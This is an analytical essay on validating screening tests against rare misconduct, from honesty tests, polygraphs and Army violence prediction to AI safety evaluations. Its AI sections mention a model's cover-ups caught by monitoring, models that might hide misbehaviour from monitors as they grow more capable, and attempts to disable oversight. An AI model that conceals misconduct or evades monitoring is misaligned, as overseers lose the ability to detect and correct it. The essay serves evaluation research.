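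In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) object that ranking corrected validities alongside uncorrected ones confuses differences between tests with differences in how researchers treated them. In *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) answer that most of these complaints are unrelated to their rule of leaving doubtful cases uncorrected. In *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, Schoen (2023) doubts that anyone should base hiring on corrected validities.

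Sackett and colleagues seem right that a correction from one kind of study shouldn't be applied to another without evidence. But an uncorrected validity estimate is closer to a lower limit than a best estimate, and their critics have shown that the difference could sometimes matter. Researchers have also been confident that larger corrections were needed, as when Le and Schmidt (2006) reported that the usual way of handling indirect restriction seriously underestimated the validity of the government ability test.

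In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) examined 649 validity coefficients for ability tests from four periods and found that applicants for a given occupation have become more alike as education has spread. Comparing hires with today's applicants therefore gives only a minimal correction for range restriction in about 75 percent of cases. Uncorrected validities have also fallen sharply, apparently because much of the selection now happens through educational requirements, before anyone takes a test.

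### Observing people who failed

The direct solution is to admit some people who failed the test. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on hiring tests, advised hiring applicants for the experiment regardless of their scores when an employer had too few experienced staff to study.

*The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) describes how US Army Air Forces psychologists obtained permission in 1943 to waive the test requirements for pilot training. At the time, the first stage of testing disqualified between a quarter and half of applicants, and later tests disqualified many more. The psychologists had formulas for estimating how the rejected men would have performed, but they wanted to check the assumptions and thought real outcomes would persuade laymen more than calculations. They recruited 1,311 men, about 42 percent of whom had scored below the pass mark, and left the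 aptitude scores out of the men's service records so that instructors wouldn't treat them differently. Only 20 percent of the group completed training.

In 1976 the US military ran a similar experiment by accident. According to CNA, a research organization that studies the armed forces, an error in calibrating a new entrance test inflated applicants' scores. The Navy enlisted several thousand men who should have failed. *Relationship of Mental and Educational Levels of Navy Male Enlisted Personnel* (Cory, Foley and Booth-Kewley, 1991) traced the careers of about 71,000 recruits from that year and compared the men admitted by mistake with the lowest-scoring group the Navy would have accepted anyway.

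The men admitted by mistake won fewer promotions and were more likely to leave early, but their rate of misconduct (demotions, desertions and unauthorized absences combined) was about the same. The comparison was between neighboring groups, so only a fairly strong relationship would have shown up, and the test measured ability, not honesty. Even so, if the Navy had known how rejected applicants would have differed in performance, it would not have known how they would have differed in misconduct. Whether a recruit had finished high school was a better predictor of misconduct.

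### Models that never reach the public

None of these psychologists studied AI models, so applying their research to AI is an inference, but the restriction is probably severe there. Sackett and colleagues' main reassurance was that employers seldom select people with one test and then study a near copy of it, though they made an exception for cases such as a new version of an old ability test. AI developers are often in that position because they can test a model repeatedly during training with evaluations much like the ones they run before release. A model that reaches the final round has already done well on similar tests.

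Released models therefore tend to score near the top of standard safety tests, where a test can barely distinguish them. Suppose one model fails a type of safety prompt once in 1,000 times and another fails twice as often. On a test of 1,000 such prompts, the worse model will match or beat the better one about 39 percent of the time. If a researcher then finds no relationship between scores and behavior in deployment, the test may be useless, or the unsafe models it could detect may never have been released.

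Selection can even reverse a correlation. Suppose two safety tests correlate .40 across all the models a developer might release, and the developer releases the half with the best combined scores. Among the released models, the correlation is about −.08. If the developer releases only the top tenth, it is about −.43. The correlation turns negative because a model that did poorly on one test must have done very well on the other to be released. Selection could explain part of the disagreement that Desai and colleagues found among safety benchmarks, since outside researchers can mostly test only models that developers chose to release, though the benchmarks may just measure different things.

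Retraining a model until it passes makes its score harder to interpret. If retraining mostly improves its answers to the test, a score of 99 percent no longer predicts what it would have before. Repeated testing also gives an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck. If it has a 20 percent chance of passing a noisy test, and retraining changes nothing, it has about a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

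### Why a formula can't fill the gap

To correct a correlation among released models, a developer needs U, which depends on how widely scores vary among all the models it might have released. It is not obvious which models belong in that group. It could include every version saved during training, every model the company abandoned, or the models it would have built with a different method, and each choice gives a different U.

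With so few models, the estimate is too imprecise to be of much use, even after correction. If the correlation between test scores and later behavior is .25 across 20 released models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.22 to .62. Applying the correction with U = 1.66 raises the estimate to .39 and widens the interval to about −.35 to .80.

A regression slope, the average increase in misbehavior during use for each additional test failure, is a better quantity to estimate than a correlation. Oh and colleagues note that selecting models directly on their test scores doesn't bias the slope. But selection narrows the range of scores, which makes the estimate less precise. A developer that releases only the top-scoring half needs about 2.75 times as many models to estimate the slope as precisely as it could without selection. Retraining against the test can still change the slope.

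The formula's biggest weakness for worst-case behavior is its assumption of a straight line. Models that pass may all have low average rates of misbehavior, with no visible trend, while those that fail range from harmless to disastrous. Allred's first imaginary data set had this shape, and an observer who saw only its high scorers would learn nothing about the rest. The formula also concerns a single criterion, so a developer that recovered the relationship between test scores and average misbehavior could not assume that the same relationship holds for acts that occur once in a million uses. In the Navy's case, for example, the below-standard recruits differed from the others in promotion but not in misconduct.

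### Where the missing outcomes could come from

A developer can't copy the Air Forces by releasing a model that failed its evaluations to the public, because the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the experiment. It can instead look for outcomes in settings where mistakes do less harm.

Internal use is the most natural source of data on unreleased models. Employees often use a model before its release, including versions that later training will change. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found rare cover-ups in earlier versions and none in the final one, so public users would never have seen this behavior. For a validation study, a developer would have to keep each version's test scores and compare them with how that version behaved in internal use. However, employees' tasks differ from the public's, and a company would presumably restrict a model that had done badly on the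 tests, which would again hide its worst behavior.

Earlier training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, restore some of the missing range. A developer could give each one the safety tests and then a long series of realistic tasks in a sealed environment. It could include checkpoints that failed the tests badly, because no real user would be at risk. The tasks could come from the replays of past conversations that Williams and colleagues used for forecasting. But 20 checkpoints from one training run are much less informative than 20 separately developed models, because the checkpoints share most of their data and probably many of their flaws. Test scores and conduct may also both improve just because training has gone on longer. That would produce a strong correlation, but it would be little help in predicting the next model's conduct.

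In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small share of users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. If those users account for 1 percent of a billion daily uses, one day provides ten million observations. If the developer finds no failures and would have detected any that occurred, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 10 million, which still allows up to 300 failures a day at full scale. This is far better evidence about rare behavior than most test sets provide. But it covers only models that the developer already considered safe enough for a limited release, so it does little to show whether the tests rejected the right models.

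Mistakes could help with that, as the Navy's did. If a developer discovers that a broken evaluation wrongly passed a model, it can fix the evaluation, work out what the model should have scored, and check whether the model did worse in use than those that passed properly. One such case would prove little, but developers could pool their cases if they kept comparable records.

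## How well honesty tests predict misconduct at work

Honesty tests are the closest equivalent in hiring to a safety evaluation of an AI model, because employers use them to predict harm. Psychologists have compared people's test scores with their conduct hundreds of times. The usual average correlation is between .2 and .3, but estimates range from about .1 to almost 1, and much of the difference depends on how the researchers measured misconduct.

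### What the tests ask

In 1988 a US law barred most private employers from using lie detectors on job applicants, and interest in written honesty tests revived. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 businesses used these tests. Most were apparently hiring for less skilled jobs, such as shop clerk.

Overt tests ask directly about dishonesty. OTA's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) gives examples such as "how honest are you?" and whether taking small things home from work counts as stealing. Some overt tests also ask applicants to admit past thefts.

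The purpose of personality-based tests is disguised. Applicants answer questions such as "how often do you blush?" or "do you make your bed?", or mark statements such as "you love to take chances" as true or false. The tests' publishers use traits such as dependability to predict many kinds of trouble, including absence, drug use and violence as well as theft.

### The first large meta-analysis

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) statistically combines the results of many studies, using 665 validity coefficients based on 576,464 data points. Many of the coefficients came from test publishers' unpublished reports. The three psychologists had no ties to the publishers and recall starting as skeptics. They wrote this full technical report for a US defense research center and published a journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*,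 in 1993.

Across the 443 coefficients for counterproductive work behavior, the average was .47 after corrections for unreliable measurement and range restriction. The estimates varied so much (standard deviation .37) that this average isn't very informative. Studies that relied on people's own admissions averaged .58, while those that used external evidence, such as company records or supervisors' ratings, averaged .32. Concurrent studies averaged .56 and predictive studies .36. These two comparisons largely overlap, since researchers usually collected admissions at the same time as the test.

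Employers need to know how well a test given to applicants predicts misconduct that someone else later records. From studies that measured this, Ones and colleagues estimated a validity of .39 for overt tests and .29 for personality-based tests when the criterion was broad, combining things like lateness, absence, rule-breaking and theft. The figure for personality-based tests comes from 76,835 applicants and hardly varied between studies. The validity of overt tests fell to .13 when the criterion was theft alone. Ones and colleagues found no such studies of theft for personality-based tests.

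Poor records of theft probably explain only part of that drop. Ones and colleagues had no data on how reliable theft records are, so they used .69, the average for all counterproductive behavior. They calculated that if the true reliability were as low as .30, the correlation would rise only from .13 to .20. In the earlier hiring example, lowering the correlation from .30 to .13 would cut the share of serious offenders the employer avoids from 31 percent to about 17 percent.

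Some of the other results cast doubt on how precise any of these figures are. Overt tests predicted broad misconduct at .39 among applicants but at only .09 in predictive studies of existing employees, and Ones and colleagues could not readily explain the difference. In concurrent studies of employees, the corrected correlation was .94 with external measures of broad misconduct and .99 with employees' own admissions of it. No questionnaire plausibly predicts conduct that well, so either the test and the admissions measured nearly the same thing or the corrections were too large.

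### The dispute of 2012

Nearly twenty years later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, started again with stricter rules. They accepted 104 studies whose methods met professional standards, written in similar proportions by test publishers and by others. The corrected validity for counterproductive work behavior was .32, but again it depended on the source of the criterion:

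| Who reported the misconduct | Corrected validity |
|---|---|
| The employees themselves | .42 |
| Other people | .11 |
| Employee records | .15 |

They also found higher validity in studies by the tests' publishers than in other studies. For predicting job performance, the corrected validity was .27 in the publishers' studies and .12 in the rest.

Two groups of critics replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) objected that the new analysis covered only part of the available data and included scales that were not honesty tests. They considered it a serious weakness that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had not separated the effects of overlapping factors, such as study design and type of criterion. They also argued that the gap between publishers' results and others'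 doesn't prove bias, because other explanations are possible and even likely. For instance, publishers might have access to larger employers or better records.

In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) agreed that the new results confirmed a meaningful link between honesty tests and counterproductive behavior. But they complained of coding errors and of an implication that publishers produce biased research. They also wanted Van Iddekinge and colleagues to include other types of study, such as those comparing groups known to differ in honesty, or company losses before and after an employer adopts a test.

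The excluded studies tend to favor the tests, but OTA had already found problems with them. Most of the group comparisons were between convicted criminals and job applicants, and nobody has shown that convicts' attitudes resemble those of employees who steal. In one study of company losses, the largest drop came within two months of switching from lie detectors to an honesty test. Unless turnover was extraordinarily high, most employees had been hired before the switch, so something other than better hiring must have caused the drop. The only company-loss study with two control groups found no statistically significant difference.

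Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied to both critiques in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*. They reported that only about 30 percent of the studies they could obtain from the earlier meta-analysis met their standards. Some of the excluded studies checked honesty tests against lie detector results and gave corrected validities as high as .80.

Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, doubted that the stricter exclusion rules caused the lower estimates. They compared the two meta-analyses on the most relevant studies, those that tested applicants and later measured their conduct without relying on self-reports. They also judged the statistical corrections and chance differences in which studies were available to be unlikely explanations. Neither team had documented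 all the individual results it used, so nobody could trace the cause.

The two sides disagree more about how well honesty tests predict misconduct than about whether they predict it at all. For external criteria, the older analysis gives a validity of about .3 and the newer one gives .11 to .15. Undocumented data make it hard to choose between them, but the lower figures seem a safer basis for planning because much of the older evidence came from companies that sell the tests.

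### Why the criterion matters so much

Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that test scores correlated .42 with self-reported misconduct and .15 with recorded misconduct. Both figures could be accurate, since most workplace theft probably goes undetected, making a company's records a poor measure of who steals. Suppose the true correlation between test scores and misconduct were .42, and errors in the records were unrelated to the scores. The records would then show a correlation of .15 if they correlated .36 with actual misconduct (.42 × .36 ≈ .15), which is low but believable for theft.

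Self-reports, by contrast, can make a test look more predictive than it is. A person who wants to look good can deny thoughts of theft when taking the test and deny stealing when answering the questionnaire used to validate it, while someone more candid may admit both. These differences in candor would produce a correlation even if the test didn't predict theft. OTA also pointed out that admitting a past theft is itself an honest act. And if researchers can trust applicants' admissions, an employer could ask applicants what they have stolen instead of giving the test.

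Still, self-reports are informative. Ones and colleagues cite research on juvenile delinquents in which admissions correlated about .50 with actual behavior. In *Do Other-Reports of Counterproductive Work Behavior Provide an Incremental Contribution Over Self-Reports?*, Berry, Carpenter and Barratt (2012) found that employees' accounts agreed moderately to strongly with those of supervisors and coworkers. Employees also reported more misconduct than others attributed to them, presumably because much of it happens when nobody is watching. The true validity of honesty tests may therefore lie somewhere between the estimates from records and those from self-reports, but no available study shows where.

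The breadth of the criterion matters for a separate, purely statistical reason. Suppose a test correlates only .10 with each of ten kinds of minor misconduct, and these correlate .15 with one another. If all ten count equally, the test's correlation with the total is

r√k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1)c)

where r is the correlation with each behavior, k is the number of behaviors and c is the correlation between them. The result is about .21, twice the correlation with any single behavior. Whether someone oversleeps on a particular day or gets caught taking a particular item is partly luck, and luck tends to cancel out in a total. A shared tendency to break rules adds up.

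However, the test is no better than before at predicting any one of the ten behaviors. A validity of .39 for a broad total is informative about serious theft or violence only to the extent that these have the same causes as the rest of the total. Some causes seem to be shared. *Interpersonal deviance, organizational deviance, and their common correlates* (Berry, Ones and Sackett, 2007) found a corrected correlation of .62 between misconduct toward other people and misconduct toward the employer. But in a simple count of incidents, lateness and absence will usually far outnumber thefts and assaults, so a test could predict the count quite well and still be useless for predicting assaults.

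### What happened when employers caught thieves

OTA looked for studies that avoided both self-reports and broad totals. It found five in which employers hired people regardless of their test scores and later recorded who was caught stealing, or something close to it. The employers were grocery businesses, department stores and a chain of convenience stores. The test's publisher ran each study.

| People hired | Share who failed the test | Caught, among those who failed | Caught, among those who passed |
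|---|---|---|---|
| 479 | 50% | 16 of 238 (6.7%) | 1 of 241 (0.4%) |
| 3,790 | 59% | 75 of 2,220 (3.4%) | 16 of 1,570 (1.0%) |
| 527 | 67% | 28 of 354 (7.9%) | 5 of 173 (2.9%) |
| 61 | 18% | 3 of 11 (27%) | 3 of 50 (6.0%) |
| 801 | 41% | 11 of 329 (3.3%) | 10 of 472 (2.1%) |

In all five studies, people who failed the honesty test were more likely to be caught than people who passed. In the largest study, of 3,790 people, they were over three times as likely, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce. If we assume two bell curves, as we did earlier, that study's counts imply an underlying correlation of about .29. In the study of 801 people, the implied correlation is only about .12, and the difference between those who failed and those who passed could easily be due to chance.

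How accurate an honesty test looks depends on which figures are reported. At least 94 percent of the people who passed were never caught stealing, but neither were between 73 and 97 percent of those who failed. In the largest study, 97.6 percent of everyone hired was never caught, compared with 99 percent of those who passed. Some of the criteria were also questionable. One study counted mishandling cash as theft, although some of the employees may just have been careless.

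OTA also examined how undetected theft could distort such results. If thieves who are never caught have the same test scores as those who are, the recorded correlation between scores and theft is lower than the true one. But people who are good at avoiding detection may also be good at passing tests, in which case the recorded correlation could be too low, too high or about right.

In the largest study, the plain correlation between failing the test and being caught stealing was about .08, but the correlation between failing and stealing itself depends on how often the uncaught thieves failed. Suppose the company caught one thief in ten, so that 910 of the 3,790 employees were stealing. If the uncaught thieves failed the test as often as the caught ones did (82 percent of the time), the correlation between failing and stealing would be about .27. If only 56 percent of the uncaught thieves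 failed, it would be zero, and the test would have identified only the kind of thief who gets caught. The company's records fit both possibilities equally well.

### The argument over false positives

OTA concluded that the research neither clearly supported nor dismissed the claim that honesty tests predict dishonesty. It was more worried about honest applicants who fail. In published research, between 30 and 60 percent of test-takers fail, so an employer needs many more applicants than openings to use such a test. A reliable test may also reject the same honest person every time they apply for a job. Interviews and reference checks also lead to mistakes, but they are less likely to repeat the same mistake about the same person.

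Test publishers answered that many of those apparently honest people were thieves whom nobody had caught. They may be partly right. In the example with 910 thieves, if caught and uncaught thieves failed the test equally often, honest employees would make up 66 percent of those who failed, rather than 97 percent. But the publishers can't use undetected theft to excuse the false positives and also treat detected theft as proof that the test works, unless they show that both groups of thieves score alike.

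Ones and colleagues replied that OTA's objection assumes employers would otherwise hire everyone. They accepted that the base rate affects how useful the test is, especially for an employer concerned only with theft.

Psychologists also disagreed about what the critics had claimed. In 1991, Martin and Terris said several colleagues believed that nobody should use a test if most people who fail it are suitable. *Misconceptions in Martin and Terris's (1991) "Predicting Infrequent Behavior"* denies that any of the articles Martin and Terris cited took this position.

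### Later estimates

More recent work gives little reason to raise the estimates. Sackett and colleagues' revised estimate of how well honesty tests predict job performance is a validity of .31, but validity varies unusually widely across workplaces. They expect it to be .05 or less in about one workplace in ten.

Validity estimates have fallen sharply for a related kind of test, the conditional reasoning test of aggression. Its questions look like logic problems, but the answers people choose are supposed to reveal whether they find hostile behavior reasonable. An early review of 11 studies gave a validity of .44. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning Tests of Aggression*, which covered more than twice as many people, put the comparable figure for counterproductive work behavior at .16, and at .10 for the version on sale.

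*Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026) combines earlier meta-analyses of major personality traits and of behaviors such as aggression, theft and dishonesty, both at work and elsewhere. It doesn't evaluate honesty tests, and because it measures misconduct in general, it can't show whether a test would predict one rare, serious offense.

Looking only at employees who committed fraud can give a misleading picture of how well background checks work. According to Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening*, an association of fraud examiners found that 88 percent of these employees had passed a check without any warning sign. The checks may still be useful, because employers had presumably already turned away many applicants with warning signs.

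### When a machine detects the misbehavior

An AI developer that wants to validate an evaluation also has to decide what counts as misbehavior after release. Usually it can count only what users report or an automated monitor flags. Anthropic's figure for cover-ups by Mythos Preview, for example, included only those its monitoring could recognize. Such figures have the same weakness as the research on theft, though applying that research to them is an inference.

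Undetected misconduct could be a bigger problem for AI, because a model's ability to hide misbehavior may improve along with its ability to pass evaluations. A more capable model might score better on the tests and also trigger fewer alarms in use. The developer would then see a strong correlation between good scores and apparent good conduct, even if the model behaved no better than its predecessor.

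The problem with self-reports can also arise when a developer uses the same AI model, or a closely related one, to grade both the evaluation and the conversations after release. If the grader flags harmless jokes as deception, it will overcount deception in both. If it misses a certain kind of sabotage, it will find none in either. In both cases the forecast will appear to match reality, partly because the two measurements share errors. Using a different grader for each would help if the graders make different mistakes. Having people read a random sample of conversations that no monitor flagged would also help.

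A forecast of an AI system's total rate of misbehavior can mislead in the same way as a broad criterion in hiring. Common faults, such as overstating how much work was done, could make up nearly all of the total, so the forecast could be very accurate without helping the developer predict attempts to disable oversight. Developers should therefore report results for severe acts separately, even when there are too few cases to calculate a useful correlation.

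A developer that keeps transcripts has an advantage over a shop because it can search them again when it has a better monitor, while an unnoticed theft usually leaves no record of who did it. The developer can also measure what the monitor misses by planting known examples of misbehavior among ordinary transcripts. If the monitor finds 30 of 100 planted cases, the true number of similar incidents is probably about three times the number that it flagged and people confirmed. This estimate covers only misbehavior that resembles the planted examples.

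## Screening people for espionage and violence

Shops catch enough thieves to check whether an honesty test predicts theft, but security agencies catch too few spies to do the same for espionage. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and later identifies all ten. If eight had failed the test, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of spies the test detects would run from about 44 to 97 percent. In reality the agency would find only some of the spies, perhaps decades later, so it has to judge the test on indirect evidence, usually from studies of less serious and more common lies.

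### What the polygraph evidence covers

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. US agencies use it to investigate crimes and to screen employees and applicants. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed whether the evidence justified this screening, particularly at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

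The review measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing scores .50 and a perfect test scores 1. The median score was .86 across 52 sets of laboratory data and .89 across seven sets from real investigations. In laboratory studies where the test wrongly flagged about 10 percent of truthful people, it caught anywhere from 43 to 100 percent of liars.

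The National Research Council thought even these figures overstated how well the test would perform in real use. Most laboratory volunteers had lied about a staged crime and had little to lose if the examiner caught them. In the field studies, examiners often knew the evidence against a suspect, and the test itself could prompt the confession that researchers later used to check its result. Medical tests, too, seldom perform as well in general use as in their first trials, partly because those trials use patients whose condition is clear-cut.

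Screening is also harder than investigating a known event, where a question such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a definite answer. An employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not know whether a trivial lapse counts. Almost none of the studies tested this kind of question, and the only field study of screening applicants was flawed. With applicants, the agency also wants to predict future spying, but the test covers past conduct, such as drug use. The National Research Council found neither a plausible theory nor evidence connecting the two.

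### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what screening could achieve, the National Research Council assumed an accuracy index of .90, better than it thought the polygraph could manage, and worked out the results for 10,000 employees including ten spies. The examiner can set the threshold for failing to catch most spies or to accuse few loyal employees:

| Result | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to accuse few loyal employees |
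|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the suspicious threshold, about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. The lenient threshold raises that to about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass. That leaves one spy in every 1,245 people who pass, only slightly better than the one in 1,000 among untested employees. The lenient test classifies over 99.5 percent of people correctly, but declaring everyone loyal would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

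These numbers may be worse for real spies, who have the strongest reasons to learn how to beat the test. The review found enough evidence to worry that people can learn to control the responses a polygraph measures, but not enough to estimate how often this works.

It concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It also warned that officials who believe a passed test clears someone may relax other precautions. The agencies could not have learned from their own records how well their screening worked, because they disagreed about whether the test was supposed to catch major violators or elicit admissions of any violation, major or minor, and they did not collect data that could be used to check its accuracy.

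The Energy Department later cut the number of employees it tested from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing a tenth as many people means roughly a tenth as many false accusations. Each accusation becomes more credible only if spies are more common in the jobs still covered, which is plausible for the most sensitive posts but hard to confirm.

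### The practitioners' reply

Even polygraph examiners accept some of this criticism. Handler, Honts and colleagues (2009), in *Integration of Pre-Employment Polygraph Screening into the Police Selection Process*, say that an agency would struggle to justify a hiring decision based on the polygraph alone. They want police forces to set a threshold that flags applicants readily, expect many false positives, and follow up each positive result with a more specific polygraph test or a background investigation.

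The arithmetic supports them if a good follow-up exists. Suppose a follow-up investigation wrongly implicates one loyal employee in 100, recognizes 80 percent of spies, and makes errors unrelated to the polygraph's. It would reduce the 1,598 loyal employees under suspicion to about 16 and identify about six of the ten spies. But the National Research Council pointed out that medicine has more accurate tests for following up a positive screening result, and security screening does not. It agreed that a failed polygraph should at most trigger a detailed investigation.

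Handler and colleagues also value the polygraph for what applicants confess. They cite a 1995 survey of 626 US police agencies, about 62 percent of which used the polygraph in hiring. Agencies reported rejecting about a quarter of their applicants because of information that emerged only through polygraph testing. Most of it concerned illegal drugs, but 9 percent of agencies had learned of applicants' involvement in unsolved homicides, and 38 percent had learned of involvement in armed robberies.

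Investigators can check an admission, which makes it useful in a way that a polygraph chart isn't. Getting an admission also doesn't require the machine to detect lies. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with an inert device they believe is one, and it attributed any deterrent effect to the same belief. The practitioners' case is reasonable for police hiring, where undisclosed drug use is common and a confession settles the question. It is much weaker for espionage, because the agency most needs to find the spies who don't confess.

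### Predicting violent crime in the US Army

Serious violence is rare in the US Army, but the Army is large enough for researchers to study it directly. *Predicting non-familial major physical violent crime perpetration in the US Army*, a 2015 paper from the Army STARRS research program, used the records of all 975,057 soldiers who served between 2004 and 2009. Of these, 5,771 had a first recorded offense of murder, manslaughter, kidnapping, aggravated arson, aggravated assault or robbery. The researchers used machine learning to build a model that ranked soldiers by risk, based on earlier administrative records of their careers, medical treatment, previous crimes and the like.

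*Predicting non-familial major physical violent crime perpetration in the US Army* reports that the 5 percent of men with the highest predicted risk committed 36.2 percent of the men's crimes; for women, the figure was 33.1 percent. When the model was tested on a separate sample from 2011–2013, the top 5 percent committed 50.5 percent of the crimes, although the model's accuracy index was slightly lower (.77, down from about .81). In a similar model for minor violence, by Rosellini, Monahan and colleagues (2016), the top 5 percent committed about 29 percent of later crimes.

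Few validation studies of honesty tests have produced results this good. But these percentages measure the share of crimes committed by the high-risk group, and a commander deciding what to do about a particular soldier needs to know what fraction of high-risk soldiers commit crimes.

In *Improving risk prediction accuracy for new soldiers in the U.S. Army*, Bernecker, Rosellini and colleagues (2018) followed 18,838 male recruits who had filled in a long questionnaire within days of starting basic training. They combined the answers with the model based on administrative records. By the end of 2014, 186 of the men had been accused of major physical violence in cases the Army thought merited a full investigation. The 5 percent of men with the highest predicted risk accounted for 39.5 percent of these cases, compared with 33.9 percent when the prediction used administrative records alone.

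Bernecker and colleagues projected that about 79 in every 1,000 men in that top group would face such an accusation over 36 months, and about 921 would not. The rate for the top group was about seven times the average for all the men, 10.8 in 1,000. In any single month, only 3.4 in 1,000 faced one.

The model does much better than the hiring test in the earlier example. The riskiest tenth of soldiers accounted for 50 percent of the cases, compared with 31 percent for the worst-scoring tenth of applicants. But if the Army had discharged the riskiest 5 percent, it would have lost about 12 men who would not have been accused for each one who would have been, and the rate of accusations among the remaining soldiers would have fallen only from 10.8 to about 7 in 1,000.

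Bernecker and colleagues think the predictions could justify the Army sending the highest-ranked people to an inexpensive program that might reduce violence and wouldn't harm anyone who attended unnecessarily. They doubt that the predictions are accurate enough to justify anything expensive, stigmatizing or damaging to a career.

The researchers developed and tested the questionnaire's scoring on the same soldiers, so they expect it to do somewhat worse on new ones. The soldiers were also volunteers in a confidential study, and some would presumably answer differently if their answers could affect their careers.

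### Pilots after Germanwings

On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had passed the airline's selection tests in 2008, including tests of personality and interpersonal skills. He had his first bout of depression months later, during training.

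According to the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, doctors certified the co-pilot fit again in July 2009, on condition that the certificate would lapse if the depression returned. Aviation doctors who knew his history examined him every year until July 2014 and noticed nothing wrong. His symptoms reappeared that December. Two weeks before the crash, a private doctor diagnosed possible psychosis and recommended a psychiatric hospital. Neither the co-pilot nor the doctors treating him told the airline or the aviation authorities, and none of the pilots who flew with him reported any concern.

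The selection tests were given in 2008, almost seven years before the crash, when the illness may not have existed yet, so even a more thorough test might have found nothing.

Most of the specialists the BEA consulted opposed extensive psychiatric evaluation of all pilots. They said that sudden psychosis is rare and impossible to predict, that an intermittent illness may not show on the day of the examination, and that pilots can hide symptoms. Testing everyone would also ground healthy pilots for long periods while they waited for unnecessary checks. The agency agreed, but suggested closer psychiatric follow-up for pilots with a known history of mental illness.

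The usual medical standard for pilots allows a 1 percent chance of incapacitation, because the other pilot can take over. That reasoning doesn't work if one pilot is trying to crash the aircraft. The BEA argued that the target for this kind of risk should be 0.01 percent or lower, but admitted that nobody had shown how to reach it.

The BEA's other recommendations mostly aimed to get people to report problems. The co-pilot would have lost his income along with his license, and his insurance would have paid only a one-time sum of about €60,000. The BEA wanted airlines to reduce such losses, and regulators to define when pilots could fly on antidepressants under medical supervision, so that admitting to depression would not have to end a career. It asked for clear rules requiring doctors to warn the authorities when a patient's health seriously threatened the public. CBS News reported that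 the agency also recommended peer support groups. The BEA warned that adopting only some of these measures could backfire, presumably because a pilot who expects a doctor to report him, and still expects to lose his livelihood, has a reason to avoid doctors.

Not everyone agreed. Gulf Times' *Clearer rules on pilots mental health sought* reported that the European Aviation Safety Agency had already recommended more psychological tests, and that France's main pilots' union doubted that lifting medical confidentiality would help much. The two agencies' positions are largely compatible, since a test at the start of a career and a better chance of hearing about later illness address different problems. But in this case the useful information came two weeks before the crash, from a doctor treating a patient who had sought help.

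### Dispositions and circumstances

The Army data contain evidence that misconduct depends on both the kind of person an organization hires and the situation it puts them in. Answers that recruits gave in their first days predicted physical violence about as well in the third year as in the first, which suggests that the questionnaire measured something stable about them. But Bernecker and colleagues found that violence was much less common in the first months of service than later. They suggest that recruits in training have fewer opportunities because instructors supervise them closely. The men who later became violent were already in the Army during those months, so disposition alone doesn't explain the timing, though other things also changed as their careers went on.

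Research on ordinary workplaces supports the same conclusion. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño's 2010 meta-analysis, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, found that unethical choices were related to people's traits, such as a readiness to manipulate others, as well as to the decision they faced and the organization around them. Having a code of conduct made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for other influences, but enforcing one did. Much of this research is correlational, and many of the studies asked what people would do in an imagined situation. It is good evidence that circumstances matter for everyday misconduct, but much weaker evidence about murder or espionage.

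Organizations have a practical reason to change people's circumstances even if dispositions matter more. Screening can prevent only the offenses of people it identifies, and in the Army about 60 percent of the accusations concerned men outside the riskiest 5 percent. A measure that reduced everyone's rate by 40 percent would prevent about as many offenses as discharging that 5 percent, without anyone having to predict who was dangerous. Limits on authority can also reduce the harm when prediction fails, because a spy who can open only the files needed for one project has less to sell.

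Such measures can fail too. Shortly after the Germanwings crash, European regulators advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA saw some benefit in this, but noted that pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them, and that letting another person into the cockpit creates a new security risk. The reinforced door that kept the captain out was a safeguard introduced after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and designed on the assumption that the threat would come from the cabin.

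### Which lessons apply to AI

Several of the difficulties in these cases are specific to people. An honest person's fear can look like guilt on a polygraph. A pilot can become ill years after passing a test, and may hide it to protect their income and career. Deterrence depends on what employees believe about the test. We can't assume that any of these difficulties apply to an AI model without separate evidence. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so it can't change between evaluations the way a pilot's health can, although its instructions, tools and users can all change.

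Rarity alone causes other difficulties, such as many false alarms and too few known cases to check a test against, whatever the test is for.

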